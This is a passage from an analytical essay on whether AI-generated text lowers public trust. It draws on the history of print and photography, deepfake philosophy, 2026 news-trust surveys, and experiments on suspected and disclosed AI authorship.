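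One response was to control both printing and distribution. According to The Austin Chronicle's review of *The Nature of the Book*, the Danish astronomer Tycho Brahe printed his observations on his own press and delivered them by hand to noblemen and universities. This firmly established where the copies came from, but it could reach only a small readership.

Broader solutions relied on the printing trade. Master printers had their house's reputation to protect, and governments licensed books with the printers' support. When the king's printer left the word "not" out of the commandment against adultery in 1631, he had to pay a substantial fine. England ended licensing in 1695, and copyright replaced it after the trade protested. In a summary of his work for the website Rorotoko, Johns adds that scholars and experimenters had to work together to make print useful for science. They developed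 editorial techniques, scientific journals, new ideas of authorship and new ways of reading.

Johns was arguing against Elizabeth Eisenstein, who gave the technology more of the credit in her 1979 book *The Printing Press as an Agent of Change*. Duffy (2000), in *The Unacknowledged Revolution*, summarises Eisenstein's view that the spread of presses between 1460 and 1480 changed how people preserved and passed on knowledge. A press produced many copies of the same text, which scholars in different cities could compare. Eisenstein pointed to the lists of errors that authors such as Erasmus put in their books. These lists would have been little use in handwritten books, because each copy had its own mistakes.

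The dispute is partly about degree. According to Kirkus Reviews, Johns accepts that printing stabilised texts to some extent. Stallybrass concedes problems in Eisenstein's thesis but thinks the case for a printing revolution is even stronger than Eisenstein made it. The two explanations are also compatible. Identical copies made it possible to publish a correction that applied to every reader's book, but somebody still had to admit the error and print the correction. The publisher of a generated article on a website can likewise correct it for every reader, because they all see the same text, but a chatbot answers each person privately and may give the next one different wording and different mistakes.

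The history of print gives the gradual argument mixed support. Credibility took a long time to build, with more than two centuries between Gutenberg's press and copyright. But Johns's history is mostly about printers, scholars and governments changing how they worked. It contains little evidence that ordinary readers became more trusting as they read more accurate books.

### Recordings, deepfakes and faked photographs

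Readers can also check words against recordings. Rini (2019), in *Deepfakes and the Epistemic Backstop*, argues that audio and video keep testimony honest in two ways. First, they expose particular lies. Richard Nixon denied for months that he knew about the Watergate cover-up, but a tape from June 1972 later revealed that he had ordered the CIA to interfere with the investigation. Second, recordings discourage lying, because people know that someone may have recorded the events they describe. Rini considers the second effect more important.

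Deepfakes, which are recordings fabricated with machine learning, threaten trust in both recordings and what people say. Rini expects the damage to begin with sudden "backstop crises". A politician dismisses a damning recording as fake, experts argue about it for weeks, and the public realises that recordings no longer settle disputes. People then have less reason to tell the truth, and standards of honesty slip over the following years. On this account, trust in recordings can collapse quickly, and trust in what people say declines more slowly afterwards.

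Habgood-Coote (2023), in *Deepfakes and the epistemic apocalypse*, replies that recordings never guaranteed the truth by themselves. Someone who believes a news photograph relies on the photographer, the editor, the caption writer and the makers of the camera, most of whom they will never meet. This is reasonable because the profession has rules against deception and penalties for breaking them. People were already editing videos misleadingly and presenting them out of context before deepfakes existed. In Habgood-Coote's view, deepfakes therefore make a partly unreliable practice somewhat worse, rather than turning a source of direct knowledge into mere hearsay.

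The history of photography supports much of this. In 1869, a New York court tried William Mumler for fraud over "spirit photographs" that showed his customers beside dead relatives, and acquitted him. The *New York World* then asked who could ever trust a photograph again. In 1871, the Paris photographer Eugène Appert faked pictures of atrocities by pasting the heads of revolutionaries onto photographs of actors, and sold them as genuine. American newspapers became able to print photographs directly in the 1880s, but their staff kept retouching them by hand. In 1898, the editor of a photography magazine wrote that "everybody 'fakes'."

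Drawing on the historian Andie Tucher, Habgood-Coote writes that reporters in the 1880s commonly invented details to add colour, and that "fake" was a neutral word for doing so. By the late 1890s, reporters had adopted a professional identity built on facts, and "fake" had become an accusation. Newspaper photographers later made the same change. Holdouts such as the *New York Evening Graphic* were still printing staged composite pictures in the 1920s, but manipulation became less common after the 1930s.

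Rini anticipated the appeal to photography and gave four reasons why it should not reassure anyone. Video is more gripping than a still picture. Machine learning lets a liar quickly produce a second recording to support the first, so asking for more evidence no longer exposes the lie. Fakers can produce so many fakes that people give up assessing evidence and believe whatever suits them. And photographs may have remained useful only because people could check them against video. The last point doesn't explain the recovery of newspaper photography very well, since most of that recovery happened before anyone could routinely compare a photograph with a film of the same event. The points about speed and quantity are stronger, because no faker in 1898 could produce thousands of convincing pictures.

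Habgood-Coote's history is good evidence that a profession can make itself more trustworthy, but weaker evidence about public trust. In a shorter essay, *What the deep history of deepfakes tells us about trust in images* (2023), Habgood-Coote notes that photographers writing in trade magazines defended faking, but that the public may not have known about it. If so, many readers trusted newspaper pictures when they shouldn't have, and the reform made the pictures as reliable as readers already believed they were. That would be an improvement, but it would not show that readers who had lost trust regained it.

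### How far the precedents apply to generated text

The counting model helps explain how printers and photographers restored credibility by acting together. A publisher that produces one article in a thousand can build up its own record, but it barely affects the average accuracy of all articles, which readers may use to judge an unfamiliar page. A profession with shared rules can raise the average for all its members if it can identify and punish those who break the rules.

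Deception was easier to punish when it required equipment or a job. A sixteenth-century pirate printer needed a press, type, paper and somewhere to keep them. An editor could dismiss a newspaper photographer. Someone who generates articles under invented names needs none of this and can replace a discredited name the same day. Publishers now have little to lose when readers discover a deception, and this is a bigger change than the proportion of copies to originals, if Johns's figure for Luther's Bible is right.

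Habgood-Coote's reassurances about technology also apply poorly to text. In early 2023, convincing deepfakes required large sets of images, a lot of computing power and often a skilled impersonator, and Habgood-Coote suggested that removing tools and incentives might keep them rare. But even then, a short request to a free chatbot was enough to generate fluent prose. Rini's worry about mass production therefore applied to text first.

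Using print and photography as precedents may also overstate the chance that trust will return, because both are famous because they became credible. Neither history includes measurements of what readers believed from year to year. The precedents do show that predictions of permanent collapse can be wrong, since photography survived the alarm of 1869 and a similar one over digital retouching in 1985. Rini was writing about effects five to ten years ahead, which runs to 2029, so it is too early to count deepfakes as another false alarm.

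The histories apply best to publishers that keep the same name and have something to lose. A newspaper today can adopt rules for generated text, dismiss a reporter who breaks them and print a correction, much as earlier newspapers and printers did. An anonymous website that can start again under another name has much less reason to do any of this, and its readers have no lasting record to learn from.

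## What surveys show about trust in news and online information

Pollsters have asked Americans about their trust in the news media since 1972, but their questions fit the problem of generated text only loosely. Most are about "news" or "the mass media", whereas under the pooling argument, trust should fall most for unfamiliar authors and websites. Surveys can show when stated trust fell and among whom, but it is much harder to tell from them whether generated text contributed.

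### Trust in news in 2026

The largest of these surveys is the annual Digital News Report from the Reuters Institute, a journalism research centre at the University of Oxford. In late January and early February 2026, the polling firm YouGov questioned 97,520 adults online in 48 countries and territories. On average, 37% trusted the news, the lowest figure since the series began measuring trust in 2015, according to the institute's *Platforms overtake publishers to become the leading sources of news globally* (2026). Trust fell in 29 of the 48 places, most sharply in the Philippines, where it dropped ten percentage points. In the United States, 25% said they trusted most news most of the time, down from 30% in 2025.

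YouGov did not choose respondents at random, so the Institute cannot calculate a conventional margin of error. The Institute advises great caution about differences of two points or less within a country. In India, Kenya, Nigeria and South Africa, the samples represent only younger English speakers. These limits matter more for comparing countries than for judging a ten-point fall within one country.

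Gallup, an American polling company, asks a random sample of adults by telephone how much "trust and confidence" they have in the mass media, "such as newspapers, TV and radio", to report the news "fully, accurately and fairly". In September 2026, 33% answered "a great deal" or "a fair amount", up from a record low of 28% a year earlier. In *U.S. Media Trust*, Saad (2026) attributes the rise mainly to Republicans. Fischer (2026) reports in *Republicans' trust in media makes sharp comeback* that trust rose from 8% to 22% among Republicans and slipped from 51% to 50% among Democrats.

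The overall rise of five points is just small enough to be chance. Mediaite's *Trust in Media Sinks to All-Time Low* (2025) reports a 2025 sample of 1,000 adults, with a margin of error of four points. If the 2026 sample was similar, the margin of error on the difference between the two polls is slightly over five points. The change among Republicans is too large to dismiss as chance, even if only about 300 respondents were Republicans.

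The Pew Research Center also recorded a rise in the share of American adults with "a lot of" or "some" trust in information from national news organisations, to 62% in its survey of 14–20 September 2026 from 56% a year earlier. *Americans' Trust in Information From News Organizations Has Risen* (Eddy, 2026) describes modest increases among supporters of both parties and across age groups.

A poll by the data organisation USAFacts and AP-NORC, a research centre run by the Associated Press and the University of Chicago's NORC, looks much bleaker at first. *Maybe America's trust problem isn't as dire as it looks* (Radcliffe and Burton, 2026) reports that public broadcasters were the most trusted source of information, but no more than 27% of Americans had "a great deal" or "quite a bit" of trust in them.

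| Survey | What counts as trust | Interviews | Share of Americans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reuters Institute | Trusting most news most of the time | January–February 2026 | 25% (30% in 2025) |
| Gallup | "A great deal" or "a fair amount" of trust in the mass media | 1–17 September 2026 | 33% (28% in 2025) |
| Pew | "A lot of" or "some" trust in information from national news organisations | 14–20 September 2026 | 62% (56% in 2025) |
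| AP-NORC and USAFacts | "A great deal" or "quite a bit" of trust in national TV news | 29 July–10 August 2026 | 22% |

Much of the spread probably comes from the answer options each survey gives. Someone with middling trust can tell Pew that they have "some" and count as trusting, but tell AP-NORC that they have a "moderate" amount and be left out of the headline figure. When Radcliffe and Burton add the moderate answers, a majority trusts public broadcasting, local and national TV news, and local and national newspapers. It therefore makes little sense to ask which percentage is the true level of trust, and changes within one survey series are more informative.

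The changes also seem to conflict, since the Reuters Institute's American figure fell while Gallup's and Pew's rose. This may be because the Institute compares one winter with the next, while the other two compare one September with the next. Pew's figure was 67% in March 2025, 56% that September and 62% the following September, so whether trust has recently risen or fallen depends on the starting month.

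The wording of the question may matter too. In June 2026, Gallup found record lows for both television news and newspapers on its separate question about confidence in institutions, as Bannister (2026) reports in *Public Confidence in TV News and Newspapers at Record Lows, Gallup Finds*. Its question about the mass media showed a recovery only three months later.

### A decline older than generated text

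Gallup found that between 68% and 72% of Americans trusted the news media in the 1970s. It next asked in 1997, when the figure was 53%, so its polls don't show when in those two decades trust fell. By 2004, 18 years before ChatGPT, trust had fallen about 26 points to 44%. It fell another 16 points by 2025. Generated text could have contributed only to the last few years of this decline.

In Pew's surveys, 61% of Americans trusted information from national news organisations in August 2022, three months before ChatGPT's release, and 62% did four years later. By then, the generated share of new English-language articles had risen from almost nothing to about half, by Graphite's count. This is some evidence against a large, lasting effect of generated text on trust in established news organisations, but it is weak because Pew has changed its wording over the years and other events could have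 hidden an effect.

The comparison is also weak evidence about pooling, because trust in well-known names could hold steady or even rise while unknown authors lose their readers. Trust in social media is a better test, because people there see posts from many strangers. Eddy reports that trust in information from social media barely changed between 2025 and 2026, but most of the growth in generated text had already happened by then.

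Party politics has a much clearer effect. In 1997, 52% of Republicans trusted the media, close to the national average. Donald Trump's election in 2016 opened a historically wide gap between the parties, according to Fischer, and Democrats' trust peaked at 76% in 2018. Republicans and Democrats have faced much the same growth in generated text, so it can hardly explain why Republicans' trust rose by 14 points in a year while Democrats' stayed flat. If Republicans make up about three in ten adults, their change accounts for about four of the five points by which Gallup's overall figure rose.

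People can also distrust a source without suspecting it of lying. Radcliffe and Burton cite a December 2025 poll by Echelon Insights in which 47% of respondents did not trust the American government's economic statistics. Of these, 60% said the numbers did not reflect the experience of real people, and only 35% said someone was faking or manipulating the numbers. Complaints about news may be similar. The Reuters Institute found that many people were unhappy with how the news media covered immigration, inflation and wars. Admitting every error and labeling every use of AI would not by itself satisfy a reader who thinks a newspaper covers the wrong stories.

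People who tell pollsters they distrust "the media" may be thinking of outlets they don't use. The Reuters Institute found that trust in most individual news brands held up in most countries, even as trust in news as a whole fell to its lowest level. The United States was partly an exception. Trust in Fox News and CBS News fell ten points each there, and trust in CNN fell six. YouGov's *Trust in Media 2026* (2026) also reports lower trust in most of the 48 American outlets it covers, although the most and least trusted were largely the same as in earlier years.

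### Attitudes to AI in the news

The Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and News Report 2026* (2026) covers Argentina, Australia, Denmark, Finland, France, Japan, Norway, the United Kingdom and the United States. Only 12% of respondents were comfortable with news made entirely by AI, according to Abu-Fadel's *AI information gateway use grows, but audiences still reject AI-made news* (2026).

In the previous edition, Simon, Nielsen and Fletcher's *Generative AI and News Report 2025* (2025), 12% were also comfortable with news made entirely by AI, compared with 62% for news made entirely by people. *What the public wants*, a summary of that edition on the trade site Journalism.co.uk, adds that comfort increased with human involvement. Nearly four in ten people did not say they were comfortable even with news made entirely by people, so AI accounts for only part of the unease about AI-made news.

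Comfort with AI-made news did not grow as more people used generative AI. Weekly use across six countries rose from 18% in 2024 to 34% in 2025, according to the Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026). *AI is becoming an information gateway* (Simon, 2026) reports that it reached 51% in 2026. If people learned to trust AI-made news from good experiences with chatbots, comfort should have risen over the same period. The two 12% figures for comfort come from different sets of countries, so a small rise could have been missed.

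Respondents may also have seen little news that they knew was made with AI. Simon reports that 24% remembered seeing a label on AI-made content in the past week. American newspapers, at least, seldom disclose their use of AI. Many people who say they are uncomfortable with AI-made news are therefore judging articles they imagine, and some have probably read and accepted real ones without knowing it.

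People who ask a chatbot directly are much more trusting. Of the people who put factual questions to AI, 75% trusted what it told them, and the share was similar among people who asked it for advice (76%) or news (72%). People who distrust chatbots mostly don't use them, and those who notice bad answers may stop, so these figures would be high even if most of the public were sceptical. In the AP-NORC poll, which included non-users, 16% of Americans said that information from chatbots was always or often factual, up from 8% in 2024.

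Even among users, the level of trust is uncertain. In the Digital News Report, 20% of all respondents trusted chatbots' answers about news. The Decoder's *More people get news from AI chatbots, but trust remains low* (2026) reports that the share was 44% among people who use them for news, far below Simon's 72%. The two surveys cover different countries at different times, and may have asked about trust differently.

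Speed and ease are also more common reasons for using a chatbot than trust in its answers. When Simon and colleagues asked why people used AI, 64% chose faster and easier answers, and 21% said that the information was more reliable than elsewhere. People in a hurry may act on answers that they would call doubtful in a survey.

Trusting News, an American project that helps journalists earn trust, reported in 2024 that 94% of respondents to its survey wanted newsrooms to disclose their use of AI. Participating newsrooms had invited their own audiences to take the survey, and more than 6,000 people did. Because the respondents were volunteers who already followed one of these newsrooms, the result cannot be generalized to the public, least of all to people who have given up on the news.

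Readers may want generated articles labelled so that they can avoid them, not because they would think better of a publisher that used labels. In May 2026, Gallup asked Americans what a news organisation could do to increase their trust in AI-assisted content. According to Radcliffe and Burton, 39% chose nothing on the list and said their trust would be lower whatever the organisation did. Another 31% said they would trust the content more if a person had reported or verified it, and 22% if they could check it against a different source.

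These answers suggest that saying who checked an article may lead readers to trust it more than saying only that AI was involved. But people often misjudge how they would react, so measuring the effect of disclosure on trust requires showing readers the same text with and without it.

### Whether trust is worth measuring

Some critics doubt that these surveys measure anything journalists should care about. Emily Bell, who founded Columbia University's Tow Center for Digital Journalism, argued in Columbia Journalism Review's *The Trust Trap* in December 2026 that trust was never a good measure of journalism's quality. She thinks trust depends more on feelings than on facts, and that people more readily trust a credible person than a capable institution. When a populist government attacks an outlet, public trust in it falls, however good its reporting. Bell adds that foundations and technology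 companies have funded many projects to rebuild trust since 2016, with poor results.

Gallup found that Republicans' trust in the news nearly tripled between September 2025 and September 2026. American journalism probably did not improve that much in a year, and if it had, Republicans would probably not have been the only ones to notice. An editor therefore could not use the figure to judge whether the paper's articles were accurate.

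The criticism of the trust-building projects has weaker support. Trust kept falling while they ran, but it might have fallen further without them. Finding out would require comparing newsrooms that took part with similar ones that did not, which a national poll cannot do.

There is still a case for measuring trust, as long as nobody mistakes it for quality, because accurate reporting is of little use to people who won't believe it. In Bell's article, Nic Newman, who studied news influencers for the Reuters Institute, links their rise directly to distrust of "elite" media. If he is right, low trust changes where people get their information, whether or not established outlets deserve the distrust.

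A more useful measurement would compare people's trust in each outlet with that outlet's record of accuracy. YouGov's ratings of 48 outlets provide the data on trust, but measuring accuracy would require checking a large sample of each outlet's articles, which takes far more work than asking people what they think.

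## Experiments on suspected machine authorship

Unlike surveys, experiments can isolate the effect of suspecting that AI wrote a text. Since authors seldom admit to using AI, the experiments closest to ordinary reading are those that leave people to guess whether it was used.

### Mixed sets of human and AI text

In an early experiment, more than three years before ChatGPT, Jakesch, French and colleagues (2019, *AI-Mediated Communication*) asked Americans to imagine choosing an Airbnb host and to rate hosts' trustworthiness from 0 to 100 after reading their short profiles. People had written all the profiles. The researchers told one group this and told another that an AI system had written them all. Both groups gave an average rating of 66.6.

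Participants gave lower ratings to hosts whose profiles they suspected AI had written, but only when the researchers had told them that AI wrote some of the profiles without saying which. This result alone doesn't show that suspicion lowers trust, because people may be quicker to suspect a host they already dislike. The researchers therefore selected 15 profiles that other people had found machine-like and 15 that had seemed human, and showed new participants some of each.

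| What the researchers did | Average trust, human-like profiles | Average trust, machine-like profiles |
|---|---|---|
| Said that hosts wrote all the profiles | 69.3 | 71.1 |
| Said the set was mixed | 71.5 | 70.3 |
| Said the set was mixed and labelled each profile | 71.3 | 68.7 |
| Said the set was mixed and asked participants to guess each profile's origin | 69.4 | 66.2 |

Learning that the set was mixed did not lower average trust. Trust fell by about a point for machine-like profiles and rose by two for human-like ones. Even the change in the gap between them was statistically significant only in an analysis that allowed for some participants being more trusting than others. The loss was clearer when participants had to guess each profile's origin before rating the host. Only 208 people passed this experiment's attention checks, so the smaller differences in the table are very uncertain.

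These results don't fit the simplest version of pooling, because participants thought they could tell the profiles apart and sorted them by style. They took casual language and personal details as signs of a human author, and lists of facts as signs of a machine. Every suspicion was mistaken, so the hosts who lost trust had written their own profiles, but in a stiff style.

*Generative AI and Perceptual Harms* (2024) reports that later researchers found a similar loss of trust in chats, online dating and email. It also notes that readers rely on misleading cues such as wordiness and grammatical errors. However, the researchers in the email study told recipients that AI was involved, and the Airbnb participants had just watched a video of an AI system writing a profile. Neither study shows whether people would have thought of AI unprompted.

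### Whether readers suspect AI unprompted

In November 2024, Zhu and Molnar (*Blissful (A)Ignorance*, 2025) showed each of 647 Americans one of four emails from an imaginary person called Alex: a friend's thank-you message, an application to be a nanny, a cover letter for an office job or a colleague's feedback on a project. ChatGPT had written all four. The researchers told some participants that Alex had written the email word by word, some that a chatbot had generated all of it, and some that it could be either. They told a fourth group nothing about the email's origin and did not mention chatbots. Everyone then rated Alex on ten traits, including sincerity, intelligence and trustworthiness.

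On a combined scale with an average of about zero, Alex scored 0.39 as a human author and −0.94 as a chatbot user. The group with no information gave 0.43, which is statistically indistinguishable from the score for a human author. The group that knew it could be either gave 0.13. If people in that group were averaging the two possibilities, their ratings reveal how likely they thought it was that AI had written the email:

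suspicion = (0.39 − 0.13) ÷ (0.39 + 0.94) ≈ 20%.

The same calculation for the group with no information gives slightly less than zero.

Some 46% of participants had used a chatbot to write or edit a message in the previous two weeks, and on average participants guessed that 32% of Americans did so at least weekly. Yet they apparently didn't apply what they knew about AI to the email they were reading. Molnar describes this experiment and a second one, which had more than 1,300 participants in total, in an article for The Conversation. People who used AI at least every other day were no more suspicious by default than people who never used it.

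Zhu and Molnar call these impressions overly positive, and they were for emails that ChatGPT had written. Whether readers make the same mistake in daily life depends on the share of messages written entirely by AI, which is surely smaller than the share of people who sometimes use it. Someone who used a chatbot for one email last week probably wrote the others unaided. It may therefore have been about right, or even too high, to put the chance that AI wrote an unknown email in 2024 at 20%, though putting it at zero is harder to defend.

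The pooling argument therefore needs an extra step, because a growing share of generated text can lower trust only if readers think about it. Until they do, trust can stay the same while text becomes less trustworthy. A reminder can then lower trust immediately without telling readers anything new about the text. In this experiment, mentioning the possibility of AI lowered the rating about a fifth of the way from the unprompted rating to the rating for a known chatbot user.

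Readers who aren't reminded about AI may even trust AI-assisted writers more. In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026), 1,501 British adults wrote paragraphs about political issues and then edited AI versions until these reflected their views. More than 10,000 other people rated the paragraphs without being told anything about AI. They rated the AI-assisted paragraphs 23 points more informative on a 100-point scale and judged the writers more confident, better educated and more extreme in their opinions. Writers who had sounded least confident gained about 18 points in apparent confidence, while those who had sounded most confident gained 3.

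In June 2026, the researchers measured trust by giving each of 802 readers 20p and asking how much they wanted to pass to a paragraph's author, who would receive three times that amount and could return some of it. Readers passed on 1.56p more when the paragraph was AI-assisted. The difference was 2.5p where AI had strongly changed how the author came across, and 0.6p where it had changed that impression little. Another 7,996 readers shifted their opinions slightly further towards AI-assisted paragraphs than towards human ones.

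The money game measures whether readers expect a writer to treat them fairly, not whether they rely on what the writer wrote. The game does suggest that readers still reward polish even though it is now easy to produce. The writers' own honesty was little protection against this. Most disliked the idea that AI might make their views seem more extreme, but they preferred the AI version in 63% of cases. In a follow-up study, warning writers about such changes did not make them edit more or choose their own text more often.

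*Trust in Disinformation Narratives* (Song, Suau and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar result for false news. In June 2023, the researchers showed 1,601 people in Spain and Britain false stories about electric cars, vaccines and the definition of "woman". People had written half the stories and ChatGPT the other half, but authorship made no significant overall difference to how much participants trusted them. The experiment included no true stories, so it can't show whether participants could tell true from false.

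### The liar's dividend

Suspicion can also protect guilty people, who may dismiss real evidence as fake. The legal scholars Chesney and Citron named this benefit the liar's dividend. Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2025), in *The Liar's Dividend*, measured it in five experiments with more than 15,000 American adults between February 2021 and November 2022. Participants learned of a real scandal in which one of four former politicians, two from each party, had made an offensive or embarrassing remark. Some read a report with a transcript, and others watched the video. The researchers then gave some participants an invented response from the politician and gave the rest no response.

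In one response, the politician dismissed the story as misinformation and stressed how hard it is to know what is true. In another, the politician blamed political opponents for spreading it. Both responses increased support for the politician when the story was a written report. In the first experiment, 44% of participants said they would not support a politician who stayed silent, compared with 32% to 34% when the politician called the story fake. Even supporters of the opposing party became more favourable to the politician.

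Video mostly removed this benefit. Stressing uncertainty didn't help in either experiment that used video, and blaming opponents helped in only one of them, just after the 2022 elections. This supports Rini's view that recordings keep people honest, at least when the experiments took place, before convincing generated video was easy to make. The effect may be weaker now. The wording of the denials also differed, because politicians caught on video had to allege that somebody had made a deepfake, whereas those in written reports only had to deny that the story was true.

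It is unclear how much of the dividend depends on modern fears about fabrication. People could always invent written quotations, and politicians denied true stories long before language models existed. Calling a story fake won slightly more support than a plain denial, but the difference could easily be chance. Belief in the scandal also changed less consistently than support did. The clearest question about belief, used only in the last experiment, asked whether the politician really made the remark. About 44% of participants believed so when the politician stayed silent, compared with about 36% when the politician claimed the story was misinformation. Some people may support a politician for fighting back, whatever they believe about the story.

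The politician won slightly more support by falsely calling a true story fake than by apologizing, a difference of 0.10 standard deviations. But participants who read the apology trusted the media more than those who read the false denial, by 0.12 standard deviations, presumably because the apology confirmed the report. Admitting a true story therefore helps the press but leaves the politician with less support than lying would. Fact-checking may reduce the temptation to lie. In one experiment, a denial that a fact-check had rejected won the politician no more support than silence, though the gain from lying was small in that experiment anyway.

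### Warnings and general scepticism

The obvious remedy for misplaced trust is to warn people. A warning helps if it improves discernment, the gap between belief in true items and belief in false ones, but not if it only makes people doubt everything. For example, a hypothetical reader starts by believing 80% of true news items and 40% of false ones, and a warning then changes these figures in one of three ways.

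| Effect of the warning | True items believed | False items believed | Discernment | Correct judgements per 100 items, if 90 are true | Correct judgements per 100 items, if 50 are true |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No warning | 80% | 40% | 40 points | 78 | 70 |
| Doubts everything more | 70% | 30% | 40 points | 70 | 70 |
| Doubts only false items more | 80% | 20% | 60 points | 80 | 80 |
| Doubts false items much more and true ones slightly more | 75% | 25% | 50 points | 75 | 75 |

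A reader who becomes more doubtful of everything is no better at telling true from false. If half of all items are false, the reader's overall accuracy stays the same, because the extra doubt leads them to reject as many additional true items as false ones. If nine in ten items are true, the reader makes eight fewer correct judgements in every hundred.

In the last row, discernment rises from 40 to 50 points, yet the reader makes more mistakes than before if 90% of the items are true. This warning increases the number of correct judgements only if more than a quarter of the items are false. With 90 true items in a hundred, the reader wrongly doubts 4.5 more true items and believes 1.5 fewer false ones, so the warning is still worthwhile if believing a falsehood does more than three times as much harm as doubting a truth. That is plausible for medicine doses but much less so for celebrity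 news.

Real warnings have had effects of all these kinds. *Prominent misinformation interventions reduce misperceptions but increase scepticism* (Hoes, Aitken and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment conducted in autumn 2022 with about 2,000 people in each of the United States, Poland and Hong Kong. Most participants saw two posts on an imitation Facebook page containing fact-checks, advice on judging news, or news coverage of misinformation, while a control group saw none of these. Each kind of post had two versions, one typical of current practice and one meant to cause less needless doubt. Participants then rated the accuracy of three true and two false statements on a four-point scale.

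In the United States, five of the six versions reduced belief in the false statements, by between 0.14 and 0.37 points. Four also reduced belief in the true statements, by 0.10 to 0.13 points. Only the two fact-checks improved discernment. The better one focused on the false claim instead of the politician who made it, and did not significantly reduce belief in true statements. But in Poland the same approach made people doubt true statements, and one version of the news coverage worsened discernment. Effects in Hong Kong were mostly too small to distinguish from chance. The redesigned versions generally did no better than the existing ones.

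*Echoes of Doubt* (Tulin, Pantazi and colleagues, 2025) tested a lesson about generative AI on 897 Canadians in November 2023. One group watched a two-minute video showing how ChatGPT and the image generator Midjourney could produce a false story that Vladimir Putin had been convicted of war crimes. A second group saw the same tools produce a poem and a picture of a car made of potatoes, and a control group saw no video. Everyone then saw four real news items and four generated false ones, each with a headline and an image, and said whether each event had happened.

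People who had watched the Putin video were more likely to call items fake, with odds 1.16 times those of the control group. This would turn an even chance of calling an item fake into about 54%. The increase was similar for real and false items, and the video did not make people measurably better at telling them apart. The potato car group's results fell between those of the other two groups and did not differ clearly from either, so it is uncertain whether the warning about deception contributed to the effect or the demonstration of what AI can do was enough.

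The evidence for extra doubt is also fairly weak. The doubt appeared when Tulin and colleagues analysed individual answers, but when they analysed each participant's overall tendency to answer "fake", they found no significant difference between the groups. The video contained no advice on recognising false stories, so it is a fair test of alarming news reports about AI but not of a course that teaches people to check sources.

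### From one session to a lasting decline

None of this shows that warnings have caused a lasting fall in trust. When Hoes and colleagues questioned their American participants again a week later, the changes in belief had disappeared. If a warning always wears off within a week, the effects of weekly warnings will not accumulate. Several warnings a day might keep people sceptical, but trust would recover once the warnings stopped. For trust to decline gradually over years, each warning would need to have some lasting effect, or warnings would need to become steadily more frequent.

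These experiments could miss such traces because their control groups have also lived through years of headlines about fake news and AI. If those headlines have made the whole public more suspicious, the experiments measure only the effect of one more warning. Tulin and colleagues raise this possibility because their participants called slightly more than half of the items fake. In the control group alone, however, the lean towards "fake" was small enough to be due to chance.

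A session of a few minutes also leaves out much of what could make distrust last. Participants have to rate every text, but a suspicious reader at home can close the page and never return, which is how bad impressions last in Denrell's account. Participants also can't look up an author they doubt or ask a friend, so the experiments may miss ways people get over a mistaken suspicion.

Researchers could look for a slow change by repeating the Michigan experiment every year with new participants and the same emails. The group given no information about authorship would matter most. If its ratings moved away from those for a known human author and towards those of people who know that AI might be involved, people would have become habitually suspicious, even without a reminder that AI might be involved.

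## Experiments on admitting the use of AI

The simplest way for authors to be honest about using AI is to say so, which takes one sentence and spares readers from guessing. Researchers usually test the effect of disclosure by showing two groups the same work and telling only one of them about the AI. In most of these experiments, the informed group trusts the author or the text less, and this difference is called the disclosure penalty.

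### The size of the penalty

For *The transparency dilemma* (2025), Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann of the University of Arizona ran 13 experiments with more than 5,000 participants, including students, legal analysts, hiring managers and investors. Participants judged people and organisations doing ordinary work, some of whom disclosed that they had used AI. The tasks included routine emails, application letters, tax estimates and graphic design, according to Schilke and Reimann's own summary, EGADE's *I Use AI at Work*. Disclosure lowered trust in all 13 experiments. Ober (2025), in *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows*, gives three of the effects. Students trusted a professor 16% less after learning of AI use in grading, investors trusted a firm 18% less when its adverts disclosed AI, and clients trusted a graphic designer 20% less after the designer disclosed using it.

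Glessmer (2025), who writes a blog about teaching, reports that students in the grading experiment trusted the professor who used AI less than one who said nothing, and also less than one who had used a teaching assistant. They were therefore objecting to more than a professor handing the marking to someone else.

Penalties in other experiments are mostly smaller. Michigan Ross' *Readers Less Favorable Toward AI-Generated Creative Writing, Berg Research Finds* describes 16 experiments by Manav Raj, Justin Berg and Rob Seamans, with 27,000 participants between March 2023 and June 2024. Everyone read creative writing by ChatGPT, and those who knew that AI was involved rated it 6.2% lower on average. This figure is not directly comparable with the first three, because people can enjoy a story less without trusting its author less.

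*Or they could just not use it?* (Toff and Simon, 2023) tested news articles that a start-up's AI system had produced. Each of 1,483 Americans read one article, about the film *Barbie*, a summit of the BRICS countries or the criminal investigation of Hunter Biden. Some saw a label explaining that the news organisation had used AI to generate the article. Those who saw the label rated the organisation's trustworthiness at 5.5 out of 10, about 7% lower than the 5.9 given by those who did not. They did not rate the article as less accurate or fair. Trust fell mainly among people who already trusted the news and knew how journalists work. The label neither raised nor lowered trust much among people who did not trust the news at all.

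### Why people mark the author down

In *How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?* (2026), Schilke and Reimann attribute the loss of trust after disclosure to a loss of legitimacy, the sense that someone is acting properly in their role. They divide legitimacy into three judgements: whether people normally do the job this way, whether the person is making an effort, and whether the work expresses the person's own judgement. Their example is a human resources manager who uses ChatGPT to shortlist job candidates. Her colleagues may agree that the tool is fast and objective but still feel that she has skipped work she should have done herself. In an experiment and a replication, disclosure lowered all three judgements as well as trust. It is harder to show that the judgements caused the loss of trust, because people who distrust someone tend to rate them lower on everything.

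Glessmer notes that people in the 13 experiments trusted someone who used AI for a task even less than they trusted an AI system doing the task alone. Legitimacy would explain this otherwise strange result, because people expect a professor to make an effort but don't expect it of software. It would also explain why Toff and Simon's readers thought less of the news organisation while finding its article just as accurate.

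These results do not show that people dislike honesty. The comparison group usually assumes that the author worked unaided, so the penalty for admitting AI use largely measures how much an author gains from that false impression. To measure the effect of honesty itself, researchers have to compare an author who admitted using AI with one whom somebody else exposed.

### Disclosing or risking exposure

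In *Being honest about using AI at work makes people trust you less*, Schilke and Reimann (2025) found that AI users lost more trust when a third party exposed them than when they disclosed their use themselves. They conclude that being upfront may be the better policy. Whether it is depends on how likely exposure is.

Suppose disclosure costs an author d in trust and exposure costs e, and the chance of exposure is p. An author who stays silent loses nothing if nobody finds out and e if somebody does, so the expected loss is p·e. Disclosure protects trust only when

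d < p·e, or equivalently p > d ÷ e.

For the graphic designer, the penalty for disclosure, d, is 20%. If the penalty for exposure were 40%, an invented figure, the designer would do better to disclose only if the chance of exposure were above one half. At a chance of one in ten, the average penalty for silence would be 4%, a fifth of the penalty for disclosure. The table gives the chance of exposure above which disclosure is the better choice, using the three measured penalties for disclosure and a range of invented penalties for exposure.

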